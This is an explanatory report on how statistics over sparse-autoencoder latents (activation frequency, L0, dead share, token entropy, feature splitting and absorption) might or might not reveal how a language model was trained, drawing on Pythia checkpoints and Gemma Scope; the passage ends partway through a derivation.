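# What Statistics Over Many Learned Features Reveal About How a Model Was Trained

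## How features are extracted and counted

Training a neural network produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, and no programmer chooses the concepts they encode. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to identify those concepts. One of its main tools, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), splits a network's internal activity into thousands or millions of units, many of which switch on for something a person can name, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers often study these units one at a time, but they can also study the whole set by counting how many units there are, how often each one switches on, how many never do, and how many reappear when someone repeats the procedure. Because training produced the network, these counts might contain information about the training data, faults in the training, or when an ability appeared. Whether they do depends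 on what the counts measure, which depends on how researchers obtain the units.

### Activations, layers and tokens

A language model takes in text as tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks) and predicts the next one. This report concerns transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. At every token, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations. The list has a fixed length *d*, so it defines an arrow in *d*-dimensional space.

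Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) describes this stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones. A single attention or MLP component typically contributes only a small fraction of the total, so a large error in one harms the model's predictions much less than a large error in the stream itself. Much SAE work on larger models has used the residual stream at a single layer.

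Training changes the weights in many small steps. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one of those steps. A researcher can run the same text through early and late checkpoints and compare the activations.

### Superposition

Neurons, the individual entries in the list of MLP activations, are poor units to count because a single neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The residual stream has no neurons in this sense, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the neighbouring weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically but has different entries.

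The usual explanation is superposition: the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature, here, is a direction or pattern in a network's activity that the network is supposed to use to represent something. If feature *i* has direction $W_i$ and is present with strength $f_i$, the activation is the weighted sum

$$x = f_1 W_1 + f_2 W_2 + f_3 W_3 + \dots$$

A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with *d*. Using these directions causes interference, because a readout along one direction also picks up a little of the others. Interference is low when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

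Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Take two features, each present (value 1) with probability *p* and otherwise absent (value 0), and store both in one number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. Then *h* is positive when only the first feature is present and negative when only the second is. The scheme fails only when both are present and cancel to zero, which happens with probability $p^2$, or for one input in ten thousand when *p* = 1%.

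Trained networks do find arrangements like this, at least very small ones. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a model to squeeze five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were dense, the model gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the model kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The architecture was the same throughout, and the number of features the network held depended on the statistics of the data. This is the best reason for thinking that a count of features could carry information about training. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) generalises this into an ordering, with far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and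 far fewer features than possible combinations of them.

The evidence for superposition is weaker in real language models than in toy models. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise from their toy models. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several features, do not prove superposition either. If two features each align with one of two neurons, rotating the features by 45° makes both neurons respond to both features, even though the features remain at right angles. Bricken and colleagues describe another case, with a single on/off neuron and four mutually exclusive features that each predict a different next token. The average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.8) if the neuron fires for one feature and ln 2 (about 0.7) if it fires for two, so training favours the neuron that fires for two even without superposition. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody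 has measured how much each of these explanations contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model.

There is no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and used the third, which defines a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They called this definition slightly circular. So one cannot read the number of features directly from a model.

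### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE is a small second network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first from a few active units out of many. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version, for an activation *x*, as an encoder followed by a decoder:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}$$

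The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned offset, and uses the ReLU function to set negative results to zero. This gives *z*, a list of *n* numbers, where *n* is usually much larger than *d*. Each entry of *z* is the activity of one latent, which fires (or is active) when its entry is above zero. The decoder then multiplies each latent's direction, a column of $W_{dec}$, by that latent's activity and adds up the results to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The full set of latents is the dictionary, and *n* is its width.

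Training adjusts both matrices and the offsets to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises the summed activity of all latents, and λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. As a side effect, the penalty pushes every positive activity towards zero, including those that should be large. Gao and colleagues avoid this with a TopK encoder, which keeps the *k* largest entries, sets the rest to zero, and needs only the reconstruction term in the loss. A third common type, JumpReLU, gives each latent its own learned threshold and penalises the number of active latents instead of their summed activity.

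Latents of every type are often easier to interpret than neurons. Bricken and colleagues studied one latent that fires on Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The neuron whose activity tracks the latent most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

Early papers used "feature" for both a unit of the SAE and something in the network. Lieberum and colleagues deliberately separated the two, calling the unit a latent and keeping "feature" for something in the network that a latent may or may not correspond to. The distinction matters for counting because whoever trains the SAE chooses the number of latents, *n*, whether 16,000 or a million. Good reconstruction doesn't show that the latents correspond to features either. Gao and colleagues point out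 that an infinitely wide SAE with a single active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by covering the space densely with latents, yet contain no structure of interest.

### The basic statistics

**Activation frequency.** Run *N* tokens through the model and the SAE, and write $z_{t,i}$ for the activity of latent *i* on token *t*. The latent's activation frequency is the share of tokens on which it fires:

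$$\omega_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[z_{t,i} > 0]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Frequencies differ by orders of magnitude, so researchers usually plot their histogram on a logarithmic scale. In one run by Bricken and colleagues, the histogram had two humps, one near one token in a hundred thousand and the other near one in ten million. Almost all latents in the first hump were interpretable and almost none in the second (an anecdotal judgement, by their own account). They concluded that the rarer group was apparently an artefact of SAE training with no counterpart in the transformer. So even a conspicuous hump in the histogram can come from the tool.

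**L0** is the average number of latents active on one token. It equals the sum of all the activation frequencies, since both count the same firings and divide by the same number of tokens. The average frequency across a dictionary is therefore L0 divided by the number of latents. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) uses TopK SAEs with *k* = 64 and 16,384 latents in its main experiment, which fixes the average frequency at about 0.39% regardless of the model. The model can still affect how the firings are divided among the latents.

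**Explained variance.** The share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures is

$$EV = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\text{average of } \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

with $\bar{x}$ the mean activation. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the SAE does no better than guessing the mean every time. Whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct is missing from the census, and that part can matter a good deal. When Gao and colleagues replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of a 16-million-latent SAE, the model's prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

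The **dead share** of an SAE is the fraction of its latents that have not fired over a long stretch of data, often 10 million tokens. (Neurons of the model itself that fall nearly silent are called dormant neurons.) In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, each with an L0 below 300 and at least 65% of the variance explained. The dead share was about 2% with 1 million latents, 35% with 4 million and 65% with 34 million, so the largest SAE had roughly 12 million working latents.

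The number of latents counted as dead depends on how much data is checked. During SAE training, Gerasimov and colleagues mark a latent as dead if it does not fire for 20 batches of 8,192 tokens, or about 164,000 tokens. A latent that fires once in a million tokens would usually count as dead by that rule but alive by the 10-million-token rule.

**Token entropy.** Two latents can fire equally often, one always on the same word and the other on hundreds of different words. Token entropy separates them. Let $\pi_i(v)$ be the share of latent *i*'s firings that fall on vocabulary item *v*. Then

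$$H_i = -\sum_v \pi_i(v)\,\ln \pi_i(v)$$

A latent's entropy is zero if it fires on a single vocabulary item and ln *m* if it divides its firings equally among *m* items.

**Cosine similarity.** To ask whether a latent in one SAE reappears in another, researchers compare the two latents' decoder vectors, $e_i$ and $e_j$:

$$\cos(e_i, e_j) = \frac{e_i \cdot e_j}{\lVert e_i \rVert\,\lVert e_j \rVert}$$

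The cosine similarity between two latents is 1 if their directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. The usual threshold for a match is 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues match each latent to the most similar one in the other dictionary if their similarity clears the threshold, so several latents can share one partner. Hungarian matching, a stricter method, pairs latents one to one. It gave almost the same matches in their data, with an overlap of 0.978 out of 1.

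A cosine of 0.7 is too high to arise by chance, since in 512 dimensions even the closest of 16,384 random directions rarely has a cosine above 0.2. But the threshold is a lenient test of whether two latents are the same, and in this literature a latent counts as having come back if one pointing in broadly the same direction does. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46°, so two latents that each match a third can be at right angles to each other.

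### A small example

The table gives invented activities for an SAE with five latents, A to E, on a text of eight tokens.

| Token | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 2.0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 0 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| saw | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.2 | 0 |
| the | 1.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 0 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| and | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 2.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bird | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

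A feature's activation frequency is the number of non-zero entries in its column divided by eight. A and B each fire on three tokens (0.375), C on four (0.5), D on one (0.125) and E on none. The size of the entries doesn't affect the frequency, so D has the lowest non-zero frequency even though its single firing is the strongest in the table.

L0 is the average number of non-zero entries per row. The eight rows have 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 0, 1 and 1, which total 11, so L0 is 11/8 = 1.375. The five frequencies also add up to 1.375.

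One latent in five never fires, so the dead share is 20%. However, eight tokens are far too few to show that a latent is dead. A healthy latent that fires on one token in a thousand has a more than 99% chance of not firing in a text this short.

For token entropy, take C. Two of its four firings fall on "the", one on "cat" and one on "dog", so the shares are ½, ¼ and ¼, and

$$H_C = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 + \tfrac{1}{4}\ln 4 + \tfrac{1}{4}\ln 4 \approx 1.04$$

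Latents A and B fire equally often, but A fires only on "the" and has an entropy of 0, while B fires once each on three different animals and has an entropy of ln 3, about 1.10. A person looking at the table would call A a word detector and B something closer to a concept. Entropy captures this difference without anyone reading the text, so it can be used on a million latents.

### Circuits

A circuit is a set of connected components in a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. A standard example is the circuit for indirect object identification, which completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To study a circuit, researchers start from one such behaviour and look for the attention heads, MLPs or latents that produce it. They typically switch a component off, or swap in its activity from a different sentence, and check whether the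 output changes as their account predicts. Counting latents covers the whole dictionary at once, without starting from a particular behaviour. Because it involves no intervention, it does not show whether the network uses any given latent. Both methods can be applied to the same models, such as those in the Pythia family, where *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) follows circuits for this and other simple tasks through training.

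### Pythia and Gemma Scope

Much of this work on training depends on Pythia, a family of open models. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released 16 language models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each size comes in two versions, one trained on a public text collection called the Pile and the other on the same collection with near-duplicates removed. Within each version, models of every size received the same data in the same order. Each model has 154 checkpoints: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps until step 143,000. By that step, the model has processed about 300 billion tokens. The closely spaced early checkpoints are useful because a network can change a great deal in its first few hundred steps.

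Checkpoints from during training can show changes that are not visible in the finished model. Biderman and colleagues found that in the larger Pythia models, accuracy on certain tasks began to correlate with how often the relevant terms occur in the training data only after about 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training. With only one training run per configuration, researchers cannot tell whether such a pattern is due to chance. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 runs, for a total of ten seeds (random starting points) at each of five model sizes.

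The dictionaries come from Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. It has more than 400 SAEs in the main release and more than 30 million latents, though Lieberum and colleagues note that many of the latents probably overlap. It covers every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models and a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter model, at widths from about 16,000 to about 1 million. At some layers it includes SAEs of seven widths for the same activations, so one can see the effect of changing only the width. The project used more than 20% of GPT-3's training compute.

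*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extends the collection to Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It includes some SAEs trained with several seeds, and crosscoders, a variant that shares one set of latents across several layers or models. Neuronpedia's public demo page, also titled *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), lets readers explore latents of the largest model. Both collections cover finished models, either pre-trained or instruction-tuned, so anyone who wants to follow latents through pre-training has to train SAEs or crosscoders on checkpoints such as Pythia's.

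## Four views on what feature statistics measure

Researchers disagree about what these counts describe. Some treat the population of latents as a record of the model's training, while others think the numbers mostly reflect the SAE and the text run through it. Researchers who study circuits, and those who measure the network as a whole, think even accurate counts may explain less about training than their own methods do.

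### Feature populations as a record of training

A statistic over thousands of latents can be stable even if no single latent is. If a new seed replaces most latents with others that fire about as often and on about as many different tokens, the histograms barely change. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) take this position in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*. They trained SAEs on models before and after pruning (deleting some of the weights). They found that fewer than 4% of latents had a close match in an SAE with another seed, but concluded that "the statistical properties of the feature population" were stable. Their evidence is that the match rate hardly varied between pairs of seeds and fell in a similar way as they pruned more. This doesn't fully support their conclusion, since frequencies or entropies could change even if the match rate is stable.

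A population of features might also be steadier than its members for a geometric reason. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the latents that fail to recur are concentrated in subspaces that do recur. Suppose a model uses a four-dimensional subspace, and two SAEs each cover it with four latents at right angles to one another. The two sets can be rotated so that every cosine between a latent in one set and a latent in the other is 0.5 or −0.5. No latent then has a match at the usual threshold of 0.7, even though both SAEs cover the same subspace with the same number of latents.

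To read training from a population, researchers have to follow latents from one checkpoint to the next. Three groups do this in different ways. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, use a crosscoder in which each latent has one activity $f_i$ for all checkpoints but a separate decoder vector for each checkpoint θ. The sparsity penalty is

$$\lambda \sum_{\theta}\sum_i \Omega\big(f_i(x)\,\lVert W^{\theta}_{dec,i}\rVert\big)$$

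where Ω is an increasing function. At a checkpoint where the latent doesn't help to rebuild the activations, a long decoder vector adds cost and brings no benefit, so crosscoder training shrinks it. The length of the vector therefore indicates how strongly the model represents the feature at that checkpoint. From these lengths and the model's predictions, Ge and colleagues infer two phases. The model first learns how often tokens and pairs of tokens occur, and only then forms most of its sparse features.

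Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, start each SAE from the finished SAE of the previous checkpoint, so that each latent keeps its place in the dictionary. They justify this by arguing that activations change little in one training step. If the gradient has length at most *G* and activations change at most *L* times as fast as weights, a step at learning rate η moves the weights by at most η*G* and the activations by at most η*GL*, which is small. This bound covers only one step, but most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. Xu and colleagues describe three phases: latents for single tokens exist from the start, latents for broader concepts form gradually, and then both kinds settle.

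Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, train a separate SAE at each checkpoint and match latents that fire on the same tokens. They argue that a feature's history provides information that the final model lacks. Two latents can fire equally broadly at the end of training even if one has done so since the first 1% and the other arrived late, and "a snapshot cannot tell them apart". They propose a kind of selection as the explanation, in which a latent that fires in many contexts receives gradient from all of them, so it is more likely to survive, and later training mainly adjusts its direction. They say the evidence for this is correlational.

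The best argument for this view is that three different tracking methods give a similar picture, with rapid early change followed by slow refinement. Ge and colleagues and Stecher and colleagues both place a break around step 1,000, but Stecher and colleagues had no checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000, so they couldn't have placed it any earlier. All three groups also relied mainly on Pythia, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

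### Statistics of the dictionary and the data

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the SAE's seed. Anything that differs between two such SAEs cannot be a property of the model, and in their largest model the SAEs shared only 30% of their latents. They attribute this to the SAE's non-convex loss function, which has many separate low points, so the one that training reaches depends on where it starts. Larger dictionaries overlapped less than smaller ones, so there is little reason to expect the problem to go away with scale. They conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", one of many ways to divide that space into categories.

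Changing the width raises a similar problem. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit splits into simpler ones). Their example is a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents, one for each colour and each shape, needs two active latents to describe a blue square, while a dictionary of nine, one for each combination, needs only one. Both can reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the sparsity penalty favours the nine. If all the combinations are equally common, going from six latents to nine cuts L0 from 2 to 1 and each latent's activation frequency from 1/3 to 1/9, even though the model hasn't changed.

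Leask and colleagues found that small SAEs miss information that larger ones capture, while many latents in large SAEs combine simpler features, such as "blue" and "square". No SAE was both complete and atomic at any width they tried, and they recommend choosing the width to suit the task. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, and are unsure whether canonical units exist.

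Agreement between runs would not show that feature statistics reflect training, because the text could produce it. Language is sparse, in that most words and topics are absent from most passages. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, suggest that a network with random weights may preserve this sparsity, or even increase it. An SAE could then find latents for recognisable words in a network that has learned nothing. They argue that a good measure must separate what a model learned from artefacts of the data and the architecture, and they recommend repeating measurements on a randomised copy of the model. Common SAE quality scores often failed to distinguish the trained model from the randomised one. Token entropy did better, which gives some support to the idea that certain population statistics reflect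 training.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply to this kind of scepticism. They accept that SAEs often learn different dictionaries from run to run but deny that this is inevitable. They want the field to make consistency a research goal, so that independent runs on the same model and data reach equivalent dictionaries. Without consistency, researchers must relabel latents after every run, and circuits built from those latents are hard to replicate. Methods that steer a model or remove knowledge from it also rely on the targeted latent being well defined.

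Song and colleagues propose a score for two dictionaries of *n* latents each, with decoder vectors $a_i$ and $a'_i$:

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\cos(a_i,\,a'_{\sigma(i)})\big|$$

Here σ ranges over all one-to-one pairings, so the score is the average similarity under the best pairing. It is 1 if the dictionaries are identical apart from order, scale and sign.

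Their theoretical argument adapts an existing theorem about sparse codes. It assumes that every activation is an exact sum of *k* latents and that no two different combinations of *k* latents give the same activation (the spark condition). If the data is also varied enough, any two dictionaries that meet this condition and reconstruct the data perfectly are the same up to order and scale. This holds even when there are more latents than dimensions, so superposition alone doesn't rule out a unique dictionary.

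The theorem shows that a unique dictionary is possible in principle, but it gives little indication of how close existing SAEs are to one. It guarantees uniqueness for a suitable set of $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ examples. A dictionary of 16,384 latents with just two active at a time would need about 3.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> examples for this guarantee, whereas Song and colleagues trained their SAEs of that width on 500 million tokens. Fewer examples can be enough, as in a toy experiment with 16 latents, but real SAEs also never reconstruct their inputs perfectly.

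Song and colleagues trace much of the inconsistency to a mismatch between the number of latents in the SAE and the number of true features. With too many latents, several can fit the same feature equally well, and different runs learn different ones. With too few, the SAE can't represent every feature, and different runs omit different ones. Both can happen in one dictionary, because common features get more than their share of latents and rare ones get less. This would explain why frequently active latents tend to recur more reliably.

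On Pythia-160M, their TopK SAEs reached an average similarity of about 0.80, with settings chosen to maximise that score. This is compatible with the results of Paulo and Belrose, who counted the share of latents that passed a threshold on both encoder and decoder. Many latents can lack a match even when the average similarity is high. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that statistics from a single run predict fairly well which latents recur, which may make those latents easier to find.

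Song and colleagues argue that even if an SAE is merely a useful decomposition, it is much more useful if its parts are stable. That is a good answer to Paulo and Belrose but not to Heap and colleagues, because SAEs trained on a random network might also learn consistent latents. Consistency is therefore necessary but not sufficient for treating latents as the model's own features.

### Circuits first

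Researchers who study circuits can object that a change in a count doesn't show why it happened. Their standard example is grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but starts to succeed on new ones only after much more training. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers that learn modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number). They worked out the transformers' algorithm, which turns addition into rotation around a circle.

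Once researchers knew the algorithm, they could measure its growth separately from memorisation. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which applies the approach to a wider class of mathematical operations, describes two measures. Restricted loss tracks only the performance of the circuit that generalises, and excluded loss tracks the memorised solution. They show that the generalising circuit grows gradually while accuracy on new examples stays low. Accuracy jumps later, as the memorising components disappear. Defining restricted loss requires first knowing which parts of the network's computation belong to the circuit.

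Knowing a mechanism can also help researchers predict behaviour that nobody has yet seen. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of the field, describes an account of grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one under weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that generalises goes back to memorising after further training on too little data. Researchers probably could not have made this prediction from a histogram of activation frequencies.

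Counting latents doesn't test whether they have a causal effect on the model. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) reports that altering some latents with clear meanings did not have the intended effect, and argues that researchers should build causality into the search for features from the start.

Nanda and colleagues argue that reverse-engineering is one way to find measures of progress, which is a weaker claim than saying that only a known mechanism explains a change in training. Nanda also co-authored the paper by Leask and colleagues, so these positions don't come from separate groups of researchers. One limit of the approach is that researchers usually derive the measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. *A Toy Model of Universality* notes another, that the technique may not generalise beyond one task.

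Xu and colleagues call earlier mechanistic studies of training "narrowly scoped" for this reason. Stecher and colleagues add that circuits found in the final model can miss groups of latents that matter only together. Song and colleagues argue that a circuit is suspect if its latents change from run to run. This objection applies to circuits made of SAE latents, but not to the modular addition circuit, which Nanda and colleagues found without an SAE.

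### Measures that need no dictionary

Whole-network measures don't require choosing an SAE width, sparsity penalty or seed. One family uses the loss landscape, the surface formed by plotting the model's loss against its weights. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a post accompanying a 2024 paper by Jesse Hoogland and colleagues, presents the local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, which measures how broad the landscape is around a solution. Roughly, the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum scales as $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$. A low λ means a broad basin and, in this theory, a simpler solution.

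The measure comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics. For *n* training examples, the theory ranks solutions by their free energy, where lower is better:

$$F \approx nL + \lambda \ln n$$

*L* is the average loss. A more complex solution B overtakes a simpler solution A when $n(L_A - L_B)$ exceeds $(\lambda_B - \lambda_A)\ln n$. If B's loss is lower by 0.01 and its λ is higher by 10, this happens at about 9,100 examples. Under this theory, changes between stages should be abrupt. In small transformers, Hoogland and colleagues found stages in the LLC that are not visible in the loss. The LLC therefore has a better theoretical basis than an activation histogram.

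However, the theory assumes that the weights are at a point where the gradient is zero, which is generally not true during training. The post says that "it isn't clear that tracking the LLC over training is justified" and relies on the LLC's agreement with tests of the model's behaviour and structure.

Other measures of this kind include the number of directions over which a model's activations spread and the share of dormant neurons, which researchers use to study plasticity (a network's ability to keep learning). Both are simple to compute. The LLC requires an estimate at every checkpoint, but a crosscoder also takes a lot of computation, and Ge and colleagues note that its memory and computing needs grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints.

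Ge and colleagues object that theories of the whole network explain learning only at a high level and reveal little about the model's internal development. The post partly supports this objection, since the LLC showed when a stage ended, but it took separate tests to show that the model had learned token pairs in one stage and a copying circuit in another. But Ge and colleagues' evidence that models learn token pairs first also comes from comparing the model's predictions with token frequencies, which doesn't require a crosscoder.

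### Where the views part

The most basic disagreement is over whether the statistics are properties of the model. The colour and shape example shows that their absolute values depend on the SAE, but comparisons may be enough for inferring how a model was trained. If one checkpoint has a higher token entropy than another at every SAE width and with every seed, the difference probably comes from the model, even if neither value means much alone. If the order changes with the width, the difference doesn't come from the model.

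Regular patterns across layers and models, which seem to favour the population view, are evidence about training only if they are absent, or clearly different, in a network with random weights. This is because SAEs have similar loss functions and the texts have similar word frequencies, and either could produce the regularity.

We should expect the statistics to change during training because the activations change. The dispute is over whether these changes identify what the model is learning or reflect only the change in activations. A link to a known circuit or a particular ability would be much stronger evidence for the former than a curve that bends at the same time as the loss.

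Feature statistics would be useful in practice if they showed a fault or a new ability sooner than the alternatives. But many of the methods need information from later in training. Circuit measures usually require the finished mechanism, and the crosscoder of Ge and colleagues was trained on early and late checkpoints together. Stecher and colleagues can predict from firing patterns at step 1,000 which latents will last, but they fitted the predictor using the outcome at the end of the same run. To be useful as a warning, the predictor would have to work on a run that hasn't finished.

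## Feature splitting and whether a model has a definite number of features

Wider SAEs often replace one general latent with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. If a model had a definite number of features, a wide enough SAE might instead find them all, and widening it further would gain nothing. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) gives the example of a latent that fires on punctuation marks. In a wider SAE, separate latents for question marks, periods and commas may replace it, with none left for punctuation in general. The wider SAE still represents commas as punctuation, because the comma latent's decoder vector includes the punctuation direction. But someone who searched its dictionary for a punctuation latent would find none and might wrongly conclude that the model has no such feature.

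Splitting changes most of the basic statistics. Suppose that 12% of tokens are punctuation marks, of which half are commas, a third periods and a sixth question marks. Before the split, one latent fires on all of them, with an activation frequency of 12% and a token entropy of about 1.01. Afterwards, three latents have frequencies of 6%, 4% and 2%, and each has an entropy of zero if its mark is a single vocabulary item. L0 stays the same, because one latent still fires on each mark. The histogram now contains three rare, narrow latents instead of one broad one.

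### New and refined latents

A wider SAE also has new latents, which capture things that a narrower one missed. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, with widths from 768 to 98,304. They compared the SAEs in pairs, matching each latent in the wider SAE to the latent in the narrower one with the most similar decoder vector. They counted the wider SAE's latent as new if the cosine similarity was 0.7 or less, and otherwise as a refined version of something the narrower SAE already had. One new latent fires on "make sure". Its closest match in the narrower SAE, with a similarity of 0.35, fires on words like "suggest" and "note".

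Overall, about 35% of the latents in the wider SAE were new and 65% were refined. The share of new latents varies between pairs of SAEs. When the width went from 768 to 1,536 latents, 657 of the 1,536 (43%) were new. In their paper on canonical units, Leask and colleagues also found that only about a third of the latents are new when the width doubles.

Bussmann and Leask checked this division by adding latents from the 1,536-latent SAE to the 768-latent one, one at a time. Adding a new latent reduced the reconstruction error in 96% of cases. Adding a refined latent increased it in 68% of cases, because the narrower SAE already represented that information and the addition duplicated it. Adding all 657 new latents together cut the squared error by almost 10%. So the division is more than an artefact of the threshold, although they call the 0.7 cutoff somewhat arbitrary and about a third of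 the refined latents also reduced the error.

Changing the seed can also leave latents without a match, but it probably doesn't explain a share this large. According to Shi and colleagues, Leask and colleagues trained two SAEs of width 3,072 with different seeds, and 94% of the latents in one had a match in the other at the same threshold. Those SAEs were small, though, and wider ones tend to overlap less across seeds.

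The GPT-2 SAEs give no sign of a width at which the dictionary is complete. Squared error fell with every doubling of width, from 2.72 at the smallest to 1.14 at the largest. L0 rose only from 35 to 44 while the width grew 128-fold, so the average activation frequency fell from about 4.6% to 0.045%.

Some of the narrow latents are clearly related to the general one. A single latent in the 768-latent SAE fires on days of the week, and the 49,152-latent SAE has a latent for each day. The direction of the general latent is close to the average of the seven. Leask and colleagues found that many other latents combine simpler features. They based this on a second SAE, with 2,304 latents, which they trained on the decoder vectors of the 49,152-latent SAE. Shi and colleagues report that the second SAE explained 55% of the variance in those vectors, using about four latents per vector. Earlier work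 with this method broke an "Einstein" latent into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". These results show only that the decoder vectors share components, not that GPT-2 computes with them.

### Whether splitting ever stops

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, argues that the usual training objective sets no natural point at which splitting stops. The argument assumes an L1 penalty and decoder vectors of length 1. Suppose two latents with activities *a* and *b* together reconstruct an activation, with a penalty of *a* + *b*. A single latent that points along the sum of their contributions can reconstruct it equally well. Its penalty is the length of that sum, which is less than *a* + *b* unless the two latents point the same way. An SAE with unused latents can therefore lower its loss by using one for this combination.

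In the limit, each distinct direction in the data, measured from the SAE's learned offset, gets its own latent. Points very close to the offset need none, and the cutoff depends on the penalty weight λ. The width at which splitting stops therefore depends on the SAE's training text and the chosen penalty, and it can be far larger than the number of features.

Features can split even when the data has no finer structure. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on data from two round clouds of random points in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower combined loss than the best dictionary of two latents over a wide range of penalty weights. A researcher who saw 1,000 working latents would have no reason to guess that the data came from two clouds.

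### Why absorption lowers the penalty

Sometimes a general latent remains but stops firing on particular cases. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named this "feature absorption" and traced it to hierarchies, in which one feature occurs only when another does, as the word "short" occurs only when a word starts with S.

Let $v_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $v_2$ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. On the token "short", the activation is $v_1 + v_2$. An SAE with a separate latent for each direction needs an activity of 1 from both, so the L1 penalty is 2. A single merged latent would point along

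$$\frac{v_1 + v_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

and would need an activity of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Both versions reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the merged latent has a penalty about 29% lower. The SAE can keep the "starts with S" latent for every other word with that letter, so it loses nothing by silencing it on "short".

The change can also happen gradually. Let δ be the share of the "starts with S" direction that has moved into the "short" latent. With decoder vectors of length 1, the penalty on the token is

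$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$$

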